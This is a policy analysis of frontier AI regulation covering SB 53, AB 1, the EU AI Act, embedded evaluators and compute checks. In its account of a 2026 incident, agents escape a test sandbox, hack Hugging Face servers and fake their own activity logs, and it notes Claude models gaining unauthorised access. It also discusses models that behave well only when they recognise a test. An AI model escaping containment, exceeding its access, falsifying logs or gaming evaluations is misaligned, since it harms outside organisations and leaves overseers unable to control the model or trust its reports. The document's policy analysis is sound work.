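D is the hypothetical model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that only its developer's staff use. If the developer has more than $500 million in revenue, D comes under SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, incident reports and internal use. The framework must cover the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight, and the developer must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because it never releases D.

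The words "any assessment" leave the company much discretion over how thorough its assessments are. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that without a minimum standard for assessments, such a duty gives companies a reason not to investigate too closely. The Office must also restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. This protects trade secrets, but it makes the summaries less useful to legislators and to the federal agencies that would handle a threat to national security.

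The EU's model rules might not apply to D at all. They cover providers that place a model on the market. Under a recital of the Act, they should not cover a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. D's developer would have a strong case for exemption if a few researchers used D for experiments, but a weaker one if D wrote and maintained the software behind a chatbot that the company sells in Europe.

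The company might also distil D into a smaller model and sell that. The guidelines define a model broadly, partly because distillation makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The Commission could therefore argue that D and the smaller model are the same model and that the rules cover D's whole lifecycle, though no court has ruled on this.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

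In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and tried to isolate the test from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out through flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

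| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | In training runs, an agent tries to get round a block on internet access, and others start leaving messages in the package service |
| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in the service to reach the internet; an internal team notices disallowed access at around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
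| 5–7 July | OpenAI discovers that the service is compromised and takes it offline; cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 8–9 July | Agents find another way out |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own models, and it informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it |

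The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, though with more safeguards. The other, which did most of the work, was a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used. OpenAI (2026) first called it a "pre-release model", but a week later said it was a prototype the company had never intended to release. The correction matters because duties under EU law depend on whether a model is on its way to the market.

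### Who had to be told

SB 53 was the only state frontier law in force. New York's and Illinois's laws, which define a critical safety incident in the same way, had not taken effect. Arnold and Llerena go through the definition's four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth applies only if a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk by doing so.

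KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the exception for evaluations as covering the whole test. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the law's text better, since OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking skills, not deception of OpenAI. In July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, they were unsure whether the deception condition was met. They considered the catastrophic risk condition the hardest to meet, because the damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion.

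On 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI published its technical report 16 days later, along with an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That is fairly good evidence of deception and weakens the official's answer, but it does little to settle whether the condition on catastrophic risk was met. The Attorney General has opened an investigation. It is also unclear whether the definition covers the prototype at all, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and OpenAI says only that the prototype is comparable in size to GPT-5.6 Sol.

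State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The vetoed bill covered autonomous behaviour that no user had requested if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, without requiring deception or injury. But it also applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach. A prototype that never goes on the market seems to fall outside the EU AI Act, unless it shares a pretraining run with a model that is marketed. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, and one of its agents also ran code on a Hugging Face server, so OpenAI might have had to report at least that part if the breach was a "serious incident". The Act defines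 such incidents by results such as death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission could not yet fine anyone in July, although it questioned OpenAI about incidents that autumn.

So OpenAI may have had no legal duty under these AI laws to tell any government. A spokesperson said the company had contacted law enforcement and other authorities, KQED reports. SB 53 requires an incident report to include little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies, and OpenAI published far more than that. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Arnold and Llerena point out that relying on such openness is a problem because companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

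### Whether duties before release would burden research

Developers have a serious objection to rules on unreleased models, which is that the rules could hold back research. A research group may train many experimental variants and soon discard most of them. If ten successive versions each had to wait two weeks for a review, the group would lose 20 weeks of the year, even if the reviews cost little. Some safety research also requires turning off a model's safeguards, and a developer that had to explain every such test to the state might do fewer of them. OpenAI acknowledged after the attack that its new security controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

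Arnold and Llerena reply that developers are likely to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models. The models they use internally will usually be stronger than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards. A law that applies only after release therefore reaches the strongest models last. The gap between internal and public models could widen if companies use their best models to speed up AI research. For the same reason, some California legislators want a waiting period before companies use a new model to help build the next one.

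Much of the burden comes from attaching a review to every version. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports on unreleased models, which don't delay any particular experiment. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some of the information. For an urgent incident, a company could send a simple notice and provide the details after dealing with the problem. Weak controls can also delay research. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI stopped work on the prototype and its derivatives, and paused some internal work on Astra, its next model, until its security was stronger.

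AB 1, the California bill that would require a risk assessment before internal use, addresses only part of the problem. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of dangerous capabilities, which is what such an assessment would involve. The first agents reached the internet in May, when some of the models were still in training. A duty to contain and monitor models would therefore have to begin once a model in training can use tools. The duty need not require approval for each experiment, since one set of controls can protect every experiment run on the same computers.

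In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Ziosi and colleagues also urge the state to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The simplest change would be to require a short notice whenever a model gets past its containment controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. Under SB 53's 15-day limit, a notice about the escape that OpenAI's staff spotted around 26 May would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

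## Inspecting proprietary systems

Most of what the public knows about the attack on Hugging Face comes from OpenAI's account. To avoid depending on companies being this open, a regulator has to find out for itself whether the law covers a model, what the model can do, and whether the company did what it promised. Anyone with access to a chatbot can learn something about what its model can do, but almost nothing about whether the developer kept its promises.

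### What each kind of access can show

| Access | Does the law cover the model? | What can it do? | Did the company do what it promised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public product | A rough guess at training compute, from test scores | At least what the tester manages to get out of it | Whether the public safeguards stop obvious misuse |
| A version without safeguards | Better evidence, if the law uses a capability test | What a user who got round the safeguards could do | How much depends on the safeguards |
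| The weights | The number of parameters | What fine-tuning can bring out | Whether the model on sale is the one the company tested |
| Training records | The compute total and the source of the data | How abilities developed during training | Whether the promised tests took place, and when |
| Conversations with staff | Training runs missing from the records | Failures that nobody wrote up | Whether people follow the written procedures |

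Researchers call the first kind *black-box* access, because the tester sees only what goes into the model and what comes out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) compares it with access to the weights and with access to documents, code, data and the developer's own test results. The paper concludes that an auditor with the weights can attack the model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. The other materials let an auditor examine how the developer built the model and choose better tests. The paper also argues that people need to know what access an auditor had to interpret the audit properly.

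Suppose, as an invented example, that a model completes 2 of 100 hacking tasks with its safeguards on and 45 with them off. The first result shows the capability an ordinary customer gets. The second is closer to what someone would get by stealing the weights or finding a way around the filters. A regulator needs both results, because a large gap means that public safety depends heavily on the safeguards.

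A tester who has the weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt affect the probability of the forbidden answer and keep the changes that raise it, instead of guessing which prompts will get past a refusal. The weights also show the number of parameters, but the compute formula requires the number of training tokens too, which is in the training records. Those records are also the best evidence that a small model such as B learned from a larger model's answers.

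Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives three reasons why this isn't enough. Some of the worst risks arise during internal use, for example if a model tries to sabotage its successor. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal agent. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research was preparing to work inside AI companies itself, so it had an interest in this argument. The Hugging Face attack supports it, though, because a test of the final version couldn't have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development.

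### What gets in an inspector's way

Developers have good reasons to keep some information from the public, but these are much weaker reasons to keep it from a regulator that can protect it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

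In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) examines how OpenAI's proposed federal law would handle secrets. The developer would write its own safety framework and report, then decide what to withhold under exceptions that could cover almost anything. A yearly audit wouldn't fix this, because the auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework, not whether the report was complete. Khan suggests that the developer file a full, confidential copy of the report with a regulator, and that the law name someone to settle disputes over redactions.

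Inspection can also make theft easier, since every additional person or computer with access to the weights gives a thief another target. Developers have responded by bringing evaluators onto their premises. This protects the weights, but the evaluators then depend on the company for their computers and tools.

Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them work for the companies a regulator would inspect. Khan expects any credible government evaluator to hire from those companies, and so wants recusal rules and cooling-off periods. The contributors to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, illustrate the problem. One has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI, according to notes on the contributors by Ziosi and colleagues. A draft bill in the US House implies a budget of about $100 million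 a year for CAISI, the federal centre that tests models. Khan thinks salaries will strain this budget more than computing will, because testing a model is fairly cheap compared with training it.

Short testing windows make this worse. Suppose testers want to give a model 50 attempts at each of 40 difficult tasks, and each attempt takes eight hours. They need

50 × 40 × 8 = 16,000 hours

of running time. In a ten-day window they would have to run about 67 copies of the model day and night, and someone would still have to read the results. Attackers can take as long as they like.

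Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Joint research with OpenAI demonstrated that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Imagine a model that does something harmful in one task out of 1,000, but recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 2,000 test tasks, it behaves normally in only about 200, and the chance that the tester sees nothing wrong is

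0.999^200 ≈ 82 percent

If the model never recognised a test, the chance would be about 14 percent. Records of ordinary internal work can help because the model had less reason to treat that work as a test.

### What officials can demand now

The EU has the strongest powers of inspection among the regimes discussed here. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can first ask a provider for its technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an ordinary interface or for deeper access, including to the source code. It can then require the provider to correct the problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider risks a fine if it breaks the rules, gives misleading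 information, refuses access or ignores an order.

The Commission's autumn 2026 questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents belong to the first step. The Commission also asked about reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The best evidence on this is in the developers' own monitoring records, and testing models through a public interface would reveal little about it. The civil society letter described by Uuk urges the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, withdrawal and fines. The threat of a fine for misleading answers is also more effective if the Commission can detect them.

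California can demand documents under SB 53, but the law gives officials no right to test a model or examine its weights. The state receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The incident reports are exempt from requests under the state's Public Records Act, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Attorney General has no power of routine inspection but can seek further evidence when investigating a possible violation.

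Ziosi and colleagues describe the theory behind SB 53 as a division of labour. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The Carnegie report warns that California's early choices, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency, will shape how it manages these risks for years. It also urges the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. So far California has done much more to obtain companies' claims than to check them.

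Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to be audited. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors. If someone later sues a company over harm from its AI, a court can consider an audit done under this system, but the audit doesn't settle whether the company is liable. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards, starting in 2029. Illinois will require audits from 2028. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) describes a provision that would go further by having independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The Massachusetts Senate passed it in July as part of an economic development bill, but the House version doesn't include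 it, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has considerable expertise but depends on companies' consent, and some in Britain fear that legislation would end its early access to models. A developer can also agree to a test and still limit what the testers see. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about Anthropic's 2024 release of that model, infers from the published documents that the Institute had only shallow access. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn down or switch off its safety filters. The post warns that users with more time and better techniques may find dangerous abilities that testers with shallow access miss. The Institute may have better access now, two years later.

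### A compulsory test with a deadline

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would make testing compulsory. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

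Khan argues that the deadline makes the requirement weakest when the agency is busiest. Suppose the law allows 30 days, CAISI can evaluate two models at a time, and five developers submit models in the same week. If each evaluation takes the full 30 days, three of the models can go on sale without being evaluated. A developer that expected bad results would also have a reason to submit its model at the busiest time.

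The blueprint relies on publicity before a release and liability afterwards. Khan thinks this could work for most of the framework but not for the most extreme risks, because a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe. One alternative is to give CAISI a limited extension when it misses a deadline. Khan also suggests the government could test the models itself instead of licensing private assessors, since only about five companies develop frontier models in the United States.

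OpenAI's design protects companies and their customers from an agency that runs out of staff. Khan also grants that it keeps a single government censor from standing between a company and its users. A limited extension would preserve most of that protection, since the developer would know the longest it might have to wait before releasing the model. But an extension alone would only delay a release that CAISI still could not stop. The proposal Anthropic published eight days later would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

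### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside an AI company with ongoing access to its systems and records. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators and urged other frontier developers to do the same. The evaluators would verify that a company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

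Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. The six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR can publish its conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can, however, require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. The right to publish is still substantial, but its value depends on how much Anthropic treats as sensitive.

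OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company later published seven principles for outside assessors, including one that gives it time to fix problems before they publish. In November it signed agreements with four organisations, each with a narrower task than Altman's promise suggested:

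| Organisation | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Investigate whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second test, of its monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal calculations to help OpenAI monitor and debug training |

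OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents these agreements as a pilot. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but reaches the same conclusion about access.

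METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within the agreed training run. This independence doesn't help it find problems in other runs, which an evaluator with an employee's access might come across by chance.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI shows how publication can work. Apollo Research will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo Research can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If it learns something from an employee, it can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so, which at least lets readers see where evidence is missing.

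Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators. Anthropic's stated criteria rule out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But social ties can also compromise independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would often have to withdraw from an audit.

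Gyges also rejects the comparison with banking, because a bank supervisor's authority comes from the state, while METR's comes from Anthropic, which can withdraw it. This is a strong reason not to treat METR as a substitute for a regulator, but a weaker reason to deny it access, since a report by people with some social ties to the company is still more useful than no outside report.

Financial ties can also be complicated. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, with OpenAI's own researchers as its main audience. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might receive such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer. In *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No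 pressure*, Johnson (2026) writes that conflicts of interest are among the main problems for California's plans to rely on evaluators.

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research recommends that the developer make specific safety claims, such as "training did not reward the model for evading its monitors", and that the evaluator try to confirm or refute them. This gives both sides something definite to argue about, but the evaluator may look only where the developer has made a claim. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings.

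### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need company staff who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

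The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company that gives outsiders access to its research needs rules about what its staff can tell them, and an employee can break those rules while doing safety work. But even if OpenAI was justified, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking frankly, because they may not examine the exact reasons their colleagues were dismissed.

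SB 53 protects employees like these only when they report serious danger or breaches of the act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. A law that relied on embedded evaluators could also protect reports to them, and specify in advance which information employees may share. OpenAI's later pilot has rules for conversations between employees and assessors, which at least make the limits clearer to both.

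### What California's AB 1 would change

The ASSURE Act (AB 1) would legally require embedded evaluation. Speaker Robert Rivas co-authored the bill, and Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors it. Legislators may still change it considerably.

AB 1 would expand SB 53 in most of the areas where that law has proved weak:

| | SB 53 | AB 1, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 FLOP |
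| Developers with the strictest duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Outside oversight | None required | Embedded evaluators assigned by the state |
| Emergency powers | None | Orders to suspend a model's training, use or release |

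The bill would also widen the definition of a critical incident to include the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. Its spending test would apply the strictest duties to E's developer, which has no revenue. The lower compute threshold would still miss B, the small distilled model. An evaluator inside a large company might notice such a model, but nobody would be looking for one at a startup.

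Under AB 1, the state, not the developer, would assign the evaluators. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary doesn't specify who would pay them. If developers paid them directly, evaluators might worry about losing future work even though the state had chosen them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, employs its own bank examiners using fees it charges banks. California could charge AI developers a similar fee, so that the industry paid for the work but no company could reward or punish an individual evaluator. Evaluators also need a clear right to report to the state and rules on what they may publish. Otherwise, a company could use confidentiality to limit the effect of their findings.

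The power to issue emergency orders would let officials act on such a report. According to Newsweek, the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training as well as its use or release, which would cover a model that never reached the public. But the Office would need people who could judge a technical dispute within hours, because a mistaken order could interrupt a service that businesses depend on and a delayed one could let an incident spread. The bill includes a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, whose staff and budget may determine whether the emergency powers are usable.

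Mowshowitz strongly supports AB 1 but expects legislators to fix some technical problems. He writes that it follows the recommendations of a November report from the Newsom administration and goes further in places. Moses expects AI companies to resist any power to shut down their models, although a few OpenAI employees have already praised the bill. California bills usually take effect the following January, so even if AB 1 became law in autumn 2027, its duties would not normally begin until 2028. An urgency clause could bring them forward but would need a two-thirds vote.

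### Checking reported compute

An inspector with the right records can check a developer's compute total, though not by looking at the finished model alone. Suppose a cloud company's records show that a developer rented 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations per second. The upper limit is

20,000 × 10^15 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

The developer reports 6 × 10^25 operations, which is consistent with the rental records if the chips ran at about 40 percent of their peak speed. To exceed the American threshold of 10^26, they would have had to run at 64 percent, which would be unusually high for a large training run. But if the chips could do low-precision arithmetic twice as fast, 32 percent would be enough. The records therefore make the reported figure plausible but don't prove that the model is below the threshold. They also don't show how the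 chips' time was split between training the model and serving customers.

Training logs can fill in some of these gaps. They record the model's size, the data it processed and the arithmetic it used. A dishonest developer could alter them, so an inspector also needs a way to check them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save copies of a model's weights during training. An inspector could start from one copy, repeat the next stretch of training with the recorded data, and see whether the result matched the next copy. It wouldn't match if the developer had left some of that training out of the log. Repeating 1 percent of a run of 10^26 operations would take 10^24 operations, which still requires substantial computing power.

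This method works best for one continuous training run. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Developers now rely much more on the later stages of training and on the output of other models, so an inspector has to trace many separate runs.

SB 27, the second California bill, would require large developers to publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers. An embedded evaluator would be well placed to verify them by comparing them with the logs and asking engineers about discrepancies. But if a developer trained a model on rented chips and kept the run out of its internal records, the evaluator might see nothing unusual. To find the run, the state would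 also need records from the cloud company.

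## Revising the rules faster or slowing development

An inspector who can see all of a company's records still has to apply the definition in the statute, however old it is. A government can revise its rules faster, or it can slow developers down so that the rules stay current for longer, and California is considering both.

### The European Commission's power to change the threshold

A legislature can let an agency amend parts of a law. The EU does this through *delegated acts*. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use one to change the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, add benchmarks and other indicators, or update the criteria it considers when it designates a model. It must first consult experts from the member states. After it adopts the act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. They can reject the act but can't rewrite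 it. The Commission's power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

A new threshold could therefore apply within three to six months of the Commission's decision, plus drafting time. But as of December 2026, the Commission has not used its power to change the threshold from 10^25. The procedure is less of an obstacle than uncertainty about whether to raise or lower the threshold.

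### California's yearly review

In the summer of 2025, the draft of SB 53 let California's Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators removed this power by September. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the removal among several changes meant to satisfy the bill's opponents. The opponents had some reason to worry, because the Attorney General also enforces the law and could have used this power to widen his own jurisdiction.

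Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and sends recommendations to the legislature. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what it must consider:

- thresholds in international standards and federal rules, with a preference for matching any federal definition that suits the law's purposes
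- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will cover it
- how simple the definition is to apply
- whether outsiders can verify who is covered

The last three closely match tests that the lead limit for toys passes well, and they favour training compute over capability tests. The law also directs the department to keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". That gives the department a reason to raise the threshold as the leading models grow, but little reason to lower it to catch B, the small model distilled from a large one.

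The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, and its first report is due on 1 January 2027. California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* page, which tracks these reports, showed no filing as of August 2026. The department can't update the law's definition of "frontier" itself. If the legislature acts on the report in 2027, a new definition would normally take effect in January 2028, 19 months after the comments closed. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps the definition up to date.

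Events have already overtaken the review. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His administration published its recommendations on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes baseline standards set by the state and powers to order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement. Legislators introduced AB 1 and several other bills on 7 December.

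The bills came about twelve weeks after the governor's order, before the yearly review had produced its first report. A frightened legislature will look at its definitions without a reminder, so the review will matter more in a quiet year, when a definition can go out of date without legislators noticing.

Prosecutors can also use existing law. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Attorney General Rob Bonta has sued OpenAI, claiming that it did not adequately secure and monitor the models that attacked Hugging Face.

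### How an American agency changes a rule

If Congress passed a frontier AI law and let a federal agency define "frontier model" by regulation, the agency would normally have to take the following steps to change the definition. The drafting and revision times are assumptions, and the others are common or maximum periods.

| Step | What happens | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The agency gathers evidence and writes a proposal | 90 |
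| First White House review | The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs examines the costs and benefits of a significant rule | 90 |
| Notice and comment | The agency publishes the proposal, and anyone can send in objections | 60 |
| Revision | The agency answers the important comments and changes the text | 90 |
| Second White House review | The same office examines the final version | 90 |
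| Waiting period | The agency publishes the final rule, which takes effect at least 30 days later | 30 |

The total is 450 days, or about 15 months. For a rule with large economic effects, the last step normally takes 60 days instead of 30. An agency in a hurry could finish in perhaps half a year if the White House cooperated, because the reviews can end early and a comment period can be shorter.

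The one federal attempt so far was slow. The Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule under President Biden's executive order in September 2024, more than ten months after the order, and hadn't issued a final version when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

Developers work on a much shorter schedule. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, which came out on 18 November 2026, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That is shorter than the comment period in the table. This comparison slightly exaggerates the problem, because most new models don't require a new definition. But if one did, developers could release several more before the agency had finished.

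An agency can skip the comment period if it finds, for "good cause", that public procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It can skip the 30-day wait on similar grounds. It has to explain its reasons in the rule, and courts read the exception narrowly. Officials would have a strong case for acting at once if they discovered that a cheap model just below the threshold could help someone release a pathogen, but a weak one if the threshold had become outdated over three years, since they could have seen that coming and asked for comments.

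### What the courts would allow

Until 2024, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although Congress can still give an agency the power to fill in details. How freely an agency could redefine "frontier model" would therefore depend heavily on the wording of the statute. Three versions show the difference:

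- The law covers "the most advanced AI models" and says no more. The agency can publish a definition, but a court that reads the words differently can reject it.
- The law covers models trained with "more than 10^26 operations". The agency can't change the number at all.
- The law covers models above 10^26 operations, "or any other technical condition that the Secretary sets by rule to identify models capable of catastrophic harm". Congress has given this choice to the agency. A court would check that the new condition served the stated purpose and that the agency had explained it properly, but the court wouldn't pick the condition itself.

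Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, an agency also needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of vast economic or political significance. Even under the third version, companies could raise this objection if the agency lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^23 and brought in hundreds of models. The objection would be much less likely to succeed against a reduction to 5 × 10^25. An agency that had no AI statute and relied on an older law to regulate frontier models would be in the weakest position. A lawsuit can also delay a rule that eventually survives, because a court may suspend the rule while it considers the case.

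*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recommends considering statutory and regulatory definitions together. Congress can write a general definition into statute, and an agency can write a more detailed one and update it. The paper notes that some legal challenges that could defeat a regulation can't be brought against a statute. The doctrines behind those challenges apply to federal agencies, so they would not have stopped California from giving its Attorney General the power that legislators removed.

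### Codes of practice, expiry dates and private evaluators

Governments can also update the documents that accompany a law without amending the law itself. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how a provider can meet duties that the AI Act states only in general terms. Independent experts began drafting it in autumn 2024, with comments from developers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Revising the code doesn't require a vote in the European Parliament, but companies choose whether to sign it. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Revisions can keep safety tests current, but they can't fix an outdated threshold because the code can't change who the Act covers.

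An expiry date works in the opposite way, by forcing a vote. If SB 53's definition lapsed after three years, legislators would have to renew or replace it. This assumes that they'd rather act than let the law lapse, and that they can pass something in time, which they may not manage. The American statute behind the limits on computer exports expired in August 2001. President Bush kept the controls going under emergency powers, and Congress didn't pass a permanent replacement until 2018. A lapse in a frontier AI law could be worse, since a state governor might have no emergency power to keep the rules in force. Developers who disliked the law would also gain a great deal if the legislature were a few weeks late.

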